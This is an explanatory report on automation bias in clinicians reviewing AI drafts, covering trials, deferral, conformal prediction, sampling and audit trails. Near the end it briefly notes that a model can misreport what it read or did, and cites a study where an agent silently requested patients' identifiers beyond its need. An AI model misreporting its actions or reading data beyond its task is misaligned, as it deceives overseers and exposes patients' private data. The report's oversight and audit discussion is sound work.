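Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind with a language model, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and the usual medical references. The researchers gave half of the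 physicians error-free recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other half.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of the participants' top diagnosis was also lower, at 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

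These averages include the three cases where both groups had correct advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The physicians still missed some of the model's errors after twenty hours of training. Because all of them were trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped. They also had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, far more than a ward physician with forty summaries to sign before ten o'clock.

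### Does it matter that the error came from a machine?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result resembles the known effect of any wrong information on a diagnosis. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident remark can also mislead a physician. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), had treated a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But a gap like this would appear even if physicians trusted the model no more than they trust a colleague.

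Another difficulty is that the comparison group received correct advice instead of no advice, so the gap between the groups can overstate the harm from wrong advice. Suppose physicians would score 75% on the three altered cases without help, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. The gap would be 28 points, but 10 of those would come from the benefit of correct advice and 18 from the harm of wrong advice.

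A trial could separate these explanations by giving physicians the same cases with correct advice, wrong advice or none, and telling some that the advice came from a language model and others that it came from a colleague. If wrong advice did equal damage under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it did more under the language model label, physicians would be trusting the model more than a colleague.

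*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 healthcare professionals did significantly worse with incorrect AI advice than at baseline. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than no advice. This comparison doesn't show whether the same advice from a person would have done less harm.

The right remedy depends on why physicians accept a wrong diagnosis. If they trust machines too much, reminding them that language models make mistakes should help. If any plausible suggestion can mislead them, whatever its source, the hospital would do better to have them form their own view first or check the suggestion against the record.

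### A traffic light for each recommendation

The Lahore team then tested a way to make physicians more alert. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. All of them reviewed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors for both groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

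According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light's color depends on the average confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 report in the recommendation. One of these three models also gave the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear whether the light, the accuracy figure or the combination helped. The gain also isn't directly comparable with the 14-point loss in the first trial, which used a different model and compared flawed advice with correct advice.

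The light can be wrong too. Suppose a physician catches 40% of wrong drafts without a light. With the light, she catches 70% of the wrong drafts it marks red, but only 20% of those it misses, because she has relaxed. If the light marks 80% of wrong drafts red, her overall catch rate rises to 60%. If it marks only 30% red, her catch rate falls to 35%, which is worse than having no light. With these numbers, the light has to mark more than 40% of wrong drafts red to improve her catch rate. A red light on a correct draft may also lead her to change something that was right.

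The trial may have been an easy test for the light because the researchers had inserted the errors, so the rating models were checking mistakes that ChatGPT had not made by itself. In ordinary use, a model may rate its own mistake as correct, and other models may be wrong about the same thing. The raters also can't detect a problem that lies outside the information they receive, such as a change to the warfarin dose after the agent read the record.

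Qazi and colleagues intended the accuracy figure to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes. As models improve, the figure may approach 100% and reassure physicians instead, even though it was measured on test questions and not on their own patients.

### Seeing the answer first

Physicians are more likely to follow an AI's recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The nearly 800 participants ranged from laypeople to primary care physicians. Those who saw the AI's recommendation first, even physicians, tended to defer to it more, and the effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an explanation written by a language model.

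This is bad news for the discharge summary, where the physician always sees the agent's text first.

But physicians don't always adopt a model's output. In the two Chinese hospitals that used the PreA chatbot, Tao and colleagues found no sign that specialists had copied its reports into their notes. The specialists read each report before meeting the patient and could then correct it from the conversation. A physician signing summaries at a desk may not have the patient there as a second source of information.

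### How much experience protects

Inexperienced physicians follow wrong advice more often than experienced ones, but findings differ on how much experience helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either roughly right or deliberately wrong. The residents chose the next step for each case, such as a biopsy or another scan.

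The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, choosing the next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
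| Advanced residents, choosing the next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, rating mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, rating mammograms | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, rating mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The advanced residents were almost unaffected, while very experienced radiologists lost nearly half their accuracy. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The residents read findings in words, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so a trained reader could see that the number contradicted the description. The advanced residents noticed this, and their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early residents. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, after ten cases in which the suggestions had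 all been correct.

The most worrying result is that early residents chose the right next step for malignant cases only 48% of the time when the AI gave a misleading risk estimate, down from 92%. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from five malignant cases and ten early residents, but the drop is too large to dismiss as chance.

Experience helps mainly because it gives a physician something to check the advice against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an output the harder it is to verify. A hospital therefore can't rely on job titles to decide who can review a draft.

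### Fluent text and satisfied readers

Language models write confidently whether or not they are right, which seems likely to make their mistakes harder to catch, but the evidence for this is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, some participants named fluent and plausible answers as a source of bias. Three recalled a case in which a model had nearly influenced them too much.

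The skin study comes closer to a test because it varied the explanations. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, although seeing the explanation first made them defer more to the AI.

A longer explanation can help specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning from the model raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help and by 7.2 points over a plain answer. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer. The rest may have come from radiologists spotting a faulty step in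 the reasoning.

A physician's opinion of a model's answer is a poor guide to its quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital put questions about their own difficult cases to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence and rated the answers. They later submitted new questions and rated the answers without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written each one. The models' answers received a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

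This gives Zwaan and colleagues a little support, since knowing that a machine wrote the answer didn't seem to change how physicians judged it. But the stages also differed in who questioned the models. Physicians did it themselves in the first stage, with up to ten questions per case, while researchers did it for them in the second. The study was also too small to detect a difference much smaller than half a point.

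Satisfaction was unrelated to the accuracy or relevance of the cited literature, which is the more useful finding for a hospital. Ben Shitrit and colleagues didn't measure whether the medical advice was correct. Still, a vendor's report that physicians like its drafts is not evidence that they would notice a bad one.

### Time pressure and fatigue

Physicians use optional tools less as they tire. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a physician would open the system fell by 28% with each further hour on shift. If that rate held throughout a shift, a physician who opened the system for half of her patients at the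 start would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, but late shifts may also be busier, and fading novelty may partly explain the fall over four weeks. Physicians kept using the system for some harder work, and their odds of opening it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

The trial measured use of the system, not missed errors. A tool that a physician has to open fails safely when she is exhausted, because she goes back to her own judgment. In the discharge workflow, however, the draft is already on the screen, and a tired physician can sign it without checking it, which leaves the agent's judgment in place.

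A hospital could measure this by comparing how many errors physicians correct in the first and last hours of a shift. The number of edits alone would not be enough, since the drafts may also differ between those hours.

### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects the case at hand, while deskilling is a slower problem in which experts lose an ability because software does the work for them. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, an early interview study, found that most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, although deskilling was among the risks that came up. People are unlikely to notice a gradual loss in themselves, so interviews can't establish whether deskilling occurs.

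The most widely discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting adenomas. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, 1,443 in all. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

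A fall of six percentage points would mean many missed growths. But the study compared different patients at different times and had no comparison centres without the software, so it can't rule out other causes. For example, the centres were performing many more colonoscopies by the second period, and the heavier workload could have made doctors less thorough.

Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time for people who had each performed thousands of colonoscopies to forget how. They may instead have got used to the software directing their attention and looked less carefully when it was off. That would be easier to reverse, but just as bad for patients until it was. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced attention by randomly assigning doctors to use the software, testing all of them without it at regular intervals,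 and then withdrawing it to see how quickly they recover.

The software in Poland marked suspicious areas in a live image, which is very different from drafting text. A physician who stops writing discharge summaries may instead lose practice at reading a whole chart and deciding what matters. She needs that skill to notice an omission in a draft. The risk may be greater for trainees, who might never acquire the skill, but *Large language models in emergency medicine education* bases its warning about them largely on viewpoints and surveys.

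Software can also help clinicians learn, as AI Consult may have done at Penda. An officer who commits to a plan and then sees a criticism gets practice and feedback on every patient, much more of both than a physician who edits a finished draft.

### Designing the review step

Hospitals can change the review step more easily than they can change the reviewers. The table compares five review designs for the physician with forty summaries to sign. Her review times and the ways each design might become less effective over time are illustrative assumptions.

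| Design | Extra work for forty drafts | How it can become routine |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then compare | 200 minutes at five minutes per case, or 40 minutes if she answers only a few key questions | She types a placeholder to unlock the draft |
| Evidence beside each claim | 20 minutes at half a minute per draft | The links reassure her, so she stops opening them |
| Required reasons | 13 minutes at 20 seconds per draft | She pastes the same phrase every time |
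| Planted test cases | About one extra draft, if the hospital plants one for every fifty real ones | She learns to recognise the planted drafts |
| Second reader | 120 minutes of a colleague's time at three minutes per draft | Each reader relies on the other |

Judging first has the most direct support, because the skin study found that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. But if the physician had to work out the whole summary before seeing the draft, the draft would save her almost no work. She could instead start with only the facts that would do the most harm if they were wrong or missing. For the pneumonia patient, she might write down the two or three things the family doctor most needs to know, then open the draft and look for them. This is one of the few designs that can expose omissions, because her list doesn't come from the agent.

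Judging first doesn't solve every problem, since Penda's officers also wrote before receiving the model's comments and still ignored much of its good advice. A physician who has committed to an answer may defend it, so the comparison should show her why the model's draft differs from her answer.

Showing evidence beside each claim helps experts modestly on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed possible skin cancers with an AI prediction alone, then with a prediction and its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, but only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

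A model's own explanation is a weaker check on its claim than a passage from the record, because a model can misread a case and still write a sensible explanation of its misreading. If ordinary software fetches the laboratory's result and displays it beside the claim, the physician can compare the claim with a source that the model can't change.

None of these experiments tested requiring experts to give reasons. Many systems ask for a reason only when the expert overrides the software, which makes agreeing the quickest way to finish. This could reduce careless changes to correct drafts, but it probably also lowers the catch rate. Asking for a reason when the expert accepts a high-risk item would focus effort where a missed error could do the most harm. The question has to be specific, such as which test result supports this dose, because an expert could answer almost any general question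 with "clinically appropriate".

Unlike the other designs, planted test cases measure the catch rate in ordinary work. The hospital occasionally inserts a draft with a known error, records whether the physician corrects it, and has software withdraw the draft before it can reach a patient. If physicians catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the plausible range is about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 69%. A ward with forty summaries a day and one planted draft for every fifty real ones would need 125 days to collect 100 results.

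These results would probably be more realistic than the experiments' results. Half of the cases for one group in the first Lahore trial contained planted errors, as did 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Physicians have reason to stay suspicious when errors are that frequent, but may not when they see fifty good drafts between errors. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, including its omissions, or the hospital will measure how well physicians catch the wrong kind of mistake.

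The hospital would get more from the colleague's two hours by giving them a small random sample of charts without the drafts than by using them as a second reader. The colleague could write down what each summary should contain, and comparing these notes with the signed versions would reveal what both the agent and the first physician had missed. If two readers each independently catch 40% of wrong drafts, together they catch 64%, but if each also spoils 5% of the correct drafts, together they may spoil almost 10%. Independence is also unlikely when both read the same persuasive text, and the registration of the second Lahore trial lists diffusion of responsibility among the causes of automation bias.

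## Choosing which cases an expert must review

A physician who reviews every draft spends most of her time on drafts that were already right. This is likely to lead to what *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* calls automation complacency. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is usually reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The ward physician with forty summaries to sign might catch more errors if she read eight carefully and skipped the other thirty-two.

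Deferral means handing a case to an expert because the system is uncertain or the stakes are high. The workflow scores each draft on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Ordinary software combines the two scores and compares the result with a threshold. The expert reviews every draft above the threshold and a random sample of the rest. The remaining drafts take effect without review, which moves them from A2 to A3, so the hospital has to openly permit this.

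### When a review is worth its cost

Let p now be the chance that one particular draft is wrong. The catch rate is still d, L is the loss from an uncaught error and c is the cost of the review. On average the review prevents a loss of p·d·L, so it is worth doing when

p·d·L > c

Suppose reviewing a draft takes $5 of a physician's time, an uncaught error costs $1,000 on average, and the physician catches 60% of errors. The review pays for itself if the draft has more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong. If the draft sets a warfarin dose and an error would cost $50,000, a one in 6,000 chance of error is enough to justify the review.

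The physician also spoils some correct drafts, at the wrongful override rate f. If each of these costs M, the rule becomes

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > c

If f is 2% and M is $1,000, the threshold for the ordinary draft rises from 0.8% to about 4%. A hospital that doesn't want to assign a dollar value to harm can still use the formula to rank drafts and have its physicians review as many from the top as they have time for.

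The formula treats every draft separately, but d depends on how many other drafts the physician has to read that morning.

### One thousand drafts, fifty of them wrong

Suppose a score now flags 200 of the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The last two columns again assume that reviewers introduce errors into 2% of the correct drafts they read.

| Plan | Errors corrected | Errors left | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong drafts in the end |
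|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000, catching 60% | 30 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Review the 200 flagged, catching 80% | 32 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Review the 200 flagged, catching 60% | 24 | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| Review 200 at random, catching 80% | 8 | 42 | 4 | 46 |

If reviewers never introduce errors into correct drafts, selective review leaves fewer errors than full review only if they catch more than 75% of the errors in flagged drafts. At 60%, it leaves 26 errors instead of 20, because ten errors are in unflagged drafts that nobody reviews. But if reviewers introduce errors into even 1% of the correct drafts they review, selective review leaves fewer errors at either catch rate, because they review far fewer correct drafts.

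The plan also needs a score that can identify the drafts most likely to be wrong. In this example, 20% of the flagged drafts are wrong, compared with 1.25% of the others. If the score were no better than chance, selective review would be much worse than reviewing everything.

### Whether flagging improves the review

The rise from 60% to 80% is an assumption. A physician who reviews a fifth as many drafts has more time for each and knows that errors among them are common. But the cases where a model is uncertain may also be hard for her.

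*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how clinicians respond when a system defers to them. In the study, 259 clinicians in nine US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination. The AI, a conventional prediction model, gave a separate score for each disease. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few correct ones.

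The results cover the diseases for which the software withheld a score or would have done so:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI scores shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the disease, yet they seem to have treated it as a sign that the disease was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other diseases. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

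The clinicians always did their unaided cases first, so fatigue may explain some of the difference. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a physician handles a deferred case as she would without the system. A message such as "not assessed: check for heart failure" might work better than a blank space, though nobody tested it in this study. The hospital can also measure d separately for flagged drafts by planting test errors among them.

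### Confidence as a score

The simplest score is the confidence a model states when prompted. Stated confidence is well calibrated if 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical examination questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but a gap of 9.4 points, so an accurate model can still be overconfident. Averaged across the models, the gap ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. A single hospital-wide confidence threshold for expert review would therefore miss more errors in some departments than in others.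 Newer models have replaced most of these and may have different gaps.

A well-calibrated confidence score doesn't necessarily help decide which cases an expert should review. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models could tell if brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Among patients treated for brain tumours, no model had a confidence threshold above which its error rate was 5% or less, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. At a 10% error rate, Gemma-4-12B could answer for 24.4% of the images and defer the rest, while no other model could answer for more than 2.5%. Gemma's average confidence was about 97% when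 it reported an abnormality and 90.5% when it reported none, whether or not it was right.

The models were fairly small and were given single image slices, so the figures are weak evidence of how a leading model would do with a written record. A hospital can still copy the test by trying every threshold on its own past cases and counting how many drafts each would let through at an acceptable error rate.

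Software can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next piece of text. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found these probabilities better calibrated than the confidence models stated for every model tested, though the improvement for GPT-4o was tiny. Some vendors do not release token probabilities for their reasoning models.

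Another method is to run the model several times and measure how often its answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models were still overconfident by this measure. A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. If the discharge agent had drafted the pneumonia patient's summary ten times at ten past two, all ten drafts would have listed the old warfarin dose.

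### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee, but conformal prediction adds one by using past cases with known answers. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) applied it to medical examination questions.

Suppose a model has to choose between raising, keeping and lowering a warfarin dose. The hospital runs it on 1,000 past cases and records the probability it gave to the right choice in each. In about 90% of the cases, that probability was at least 30%, so 30% becomes the cutoff. For each new patient, the software lists every choice that reaches the cutoff. If "lower" gets 80%, it is the only choice listed and the recommendation can go through. If "lower" gets 55% and "keep" gets 35%, both are listed and the case goes to a physician.

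If new cases come from the same source as the past ones, the remaining choices will include the right one at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A poor model leaves more choices and defers to the expert more often.

However, the 90% guarantee is an average over all patients and does not apply separately to the cases that skip expert review. Suppose the method narrows 600 of 1,000 new cases to one choice and leaves several choices in the other 400. If all 400 include the right choice, the method can reach 90% overall even if 100 of the 600 single choices are wrong, an error rate of about 17% among unreviewed recommendations. The method as described also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits a dosing decision better than a whole discharge summary.

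### Deferral that a system learns or chooses

A threshold on the model's uncertainty doesn't account for how good the expert is. Learned deferral trains a rule on past cases that include the model's answers and the experts' decisions, so the rule can send each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the field to a 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. It also describes separate work on experts who were not in the training data. At best, a learned rule works well for patients and experts like those it was trained on, so one trained on a hospital's consultants last year may work badly for this year's trainees.

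A hospital could instead let a general language model choose when to defer to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 descriptions of 50 synthetic patients at four stages of completeness. The models could make a diagnosis, request one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. They disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen still requested more information in half the cases with a complete record, although nothing indicated to it that the record was complete.

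Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's results with those of a version that could only diagnose or abstain. That version made 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the extra options, Qwen corrected or deferred 14 of the 32 wrong cases, but it no longer reached the right diagnosis in 43 of the 105 it had got right. Its overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed because it made new mistakes in other cases.

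Machcha and colleagues found that, for most models, adding an explicit option to abstain increased measured uncertainty more than deleting key facts from the question did. A hospital should therefore offer that option, but it shouldn't rely on the model to detect missing results, which ordinary software can check for.

### When the patients or the software change

Every threshold is set using past cases, and new ones may differ. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conventional models of kidney-disease risk on a second dataset. The conformal method gives each patient a set of possible answers, which was supposed to include the right one for 90% of patients. It did so for 97% in the original data but for only 22% to 25% in the new data. Two of the models still gave almost every new patient a single answer, so a rule that sent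 only unclear cases to an expert would have sent almost none, even though most of the answers were wrong.

A new population can also make a bad system look safe. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, met a 20% error limit on scans of healthy volunteers without deferring any to an expert. The model rarely reported an abnormality in anyone, and it missed 96% of the abnormalities in the tumour patients.

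A change of settings can break the guarantee even when the patients and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied two settings on eight small models: temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest answers, and the numerical precision at which the model is stored. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, coverage was 90% when the settings matched those used to choose the cutoff, but averaged 64% when they differed and fell to 51% in the worst case. At a lower temperature, the top answer takes most of the probability, so a right answer in second place can drop below the cutoff.

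Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a more cautious method, which finds a cutoff for each setting and uses whichever cutoff keeps the most answers. This restores the guarantee for the settings tested, but it sends more cases to the expert. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, which improved coverage on general-knowledge questions. Neither method protects a hospital from changes it doesn't know about, so its vendor contract should require notice of new versions and settings.

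### Routing in breast screening

The best trial of routing cases by risk score comes from breast screening in Sweden, and it used image-reading software instead of a language model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas.

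The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the new method was not substantially worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading work. The trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the images. Every mammogram went to at least one radiologist, so the trial does not show that low-scoring cases can go unread.

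The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) indicates what that unread group would contain. It tested two versions of a commercial system on 117,709 past mammography examinations. The newer version gave 68% of the examinations a low-risk score, and 99.9% of those were free of cancer. That is only slightly higher than the 99.2% for all the examinations. The low-risk group still contained 77 of the 937 cancers, including a third of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had also missed.

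The update also moved some cancers into the highest risk category and others out of it. Among cancers found at screening, 58 moved in and 11 moved out. Among interval cancers, 23 moved in and 24 moved out. The average score can therefore improve even when an update causes new misses, so a clinic has to recheck its threshold after each update.

### Sampling the cases nobody reviewed

A threshold can't catch an error that the system makes with high confidence, such as the outdated warfarin dose. If the hospital reviews only flagged drafts, it will never learn how many such errors it is missing. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged drafts can reveal these errors, because the selection doesn't depend on the confidence score.

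Standards from New York State's Wadsworth Center (2016) require laboratories that screen for cervical cancer to re-examine at least 10% of the slides that each technician has read as negative. Laboratories must choose these slides at random from the whole caseload, including patients at increased risk. The re-examined slides count toward the reviewer's workload limit, so a laboratory can't add them on top of a full day's work.

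In the example with 1,000 drafts, a 10% sample of the 800 unflagged ones would contain one of the ten errors on average, but there is a 35% chance that it would contain none, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the rest are correct. A ward with forty summaries a day, 32 of them unflagged, could check three of the unflagged ones a day and reach 300 in about three months. If all 300 were right, the error rate among unflagged drafts would probably be below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate after n clean cases is roughly 3/n. This assumes that the reviewer finds every error, so sampled drafts need a slower check than usual, ideally by a colleague who reads the chart before the draft.

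Rare severe harms are much harder to measure. The ward would need to review about 30,000 drafts without finding a fatal error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000, which would take 27 years at three drafts a day. Calibration figures can't rule out these harms either. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which deferral harmed patients with under-represented conditions even though the average calibration error looked small.

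The hospital can deal with this by giving the potential harm of an error priority over the uncertainty score. It might review every draft that changes the dose of a blood thinner, sample half of those that only mention one, and sample 5% of the rest. To estimate the total errors in the two sampled groups, it would count each error found in the first twice and each error found in the second twenty times. Several hospitals with the same system could pool their results to find rare errors sooner.

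The sampled drafts also give the hospital fresh cases with known answers, which it needs to recheck calibration and conformal coverage. Sampling more heavily makes sense for the first few weeks after the vendor changes the model or the ward starts admitting a different kind of patient.

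## What an audit trail records and what it can show

When a sampled draft turns out to be wrong, the hospital needs to know where the error came from and why nobody corrected it. Suppose the pneumonia patient bleeds three weeks after going home, and her family asks how the hospital decided which warfarin dose to pass on to her doctor. The signed summary gives the dose, but not which records the agent read, what it proposed or whether the physician changed anything. Those answers have to come from the audit trail, a protected record of what each person or agent accessed, proposed, approved and did, and when.

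### What to record

The log for her summary might look like this, with invented doses and numbers:

| Time | Who or what acted | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Scheduler, for the ward team | Starts job 4471: discharge summary for patient 2093; access ends with the job |
| 02:00 | Agent software | Model and exact version, settings, version 12 of the instructions, list of tools |
| 02:10 | Agent | Tool call: medications, patient 2093, present admission. Result: medication list, version 6 (warfarin 5 mg) |
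| 02:13 | Agent | Tool call: creatinine, patient 2093, present admission. Result: four values with their record numbers |
| 02:20 | Agent | Saves draft 1, full text |
| 08:30 | Ward physician | Opens draft 1 and medication list, version 7 (warfarin 4 mg) |
| 08:33 | Ward physician | Changes warfarin from 5 mg to 4 mg; rewrites a sentence about the kidneys |
| 08:34 | Ward physician | Signs the summary |
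| 08:34 | Record system | Sends the signed summary to the family doctor's address in the hospital directory |

The log needs the version number of the medication list because the list changes. Anyone who looks it up now will find 4 mg and may conclude that the agent misread the list. The log also needs the arguments of each tool call, meaning the patient, type of data and period the agent asked for. Without them, a search for INR results under the wrong code looks the same as a search for a patient who never had the test. If the hospital keeps only the signed text, nobody can tell whether the correct dose came from the agent or the physician.

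An agent that works for a person needs its own identity in the log. If it runs under the physician's login, its actions look like hers, and if it runs under a shared service account, nobody can tell who started the job. Recording the purpose of the job lets a reviewer judge whether the agent needed what it read. In the silent-access study by Lee and colleagues, many unnecessary requests for patients' identifiers left no trace in the answer, so only a log of tool calls could reveal them.

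Many organisations seem to keep much less than this. Knight writes that when someone challenges an old decision, most US health insurers can show that a person looked at it, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical problems, recommends recording enough to reconstruct a decision, but not documenting everything defensively. It recommends including the clinician's own interpretation whenever the system's output materially affects care.

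The software around the model should write the log, because a model can misreport what it read or did. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a log entry every time information moves between the outside world, the model's working text and its memory. Ordinary logs of prompts and tool calls miss some of these moves. For example, when the working text gets too long, the software may replace older parts with a summary. The paper cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. An instruction to leave a patient's HIV diagnosis out of a letter could disappear this way while the log of tool calls looked normal.

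Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, planted faults in 240 test runs. They report that their entries located the causes and caught violations that ordinary logs missed, and that the checks that need no model added microseconds of delay. Because they chose the faults themselves, the result doesn't show how the method would handle unanticipated failures.

### Provenance and AuditEvent

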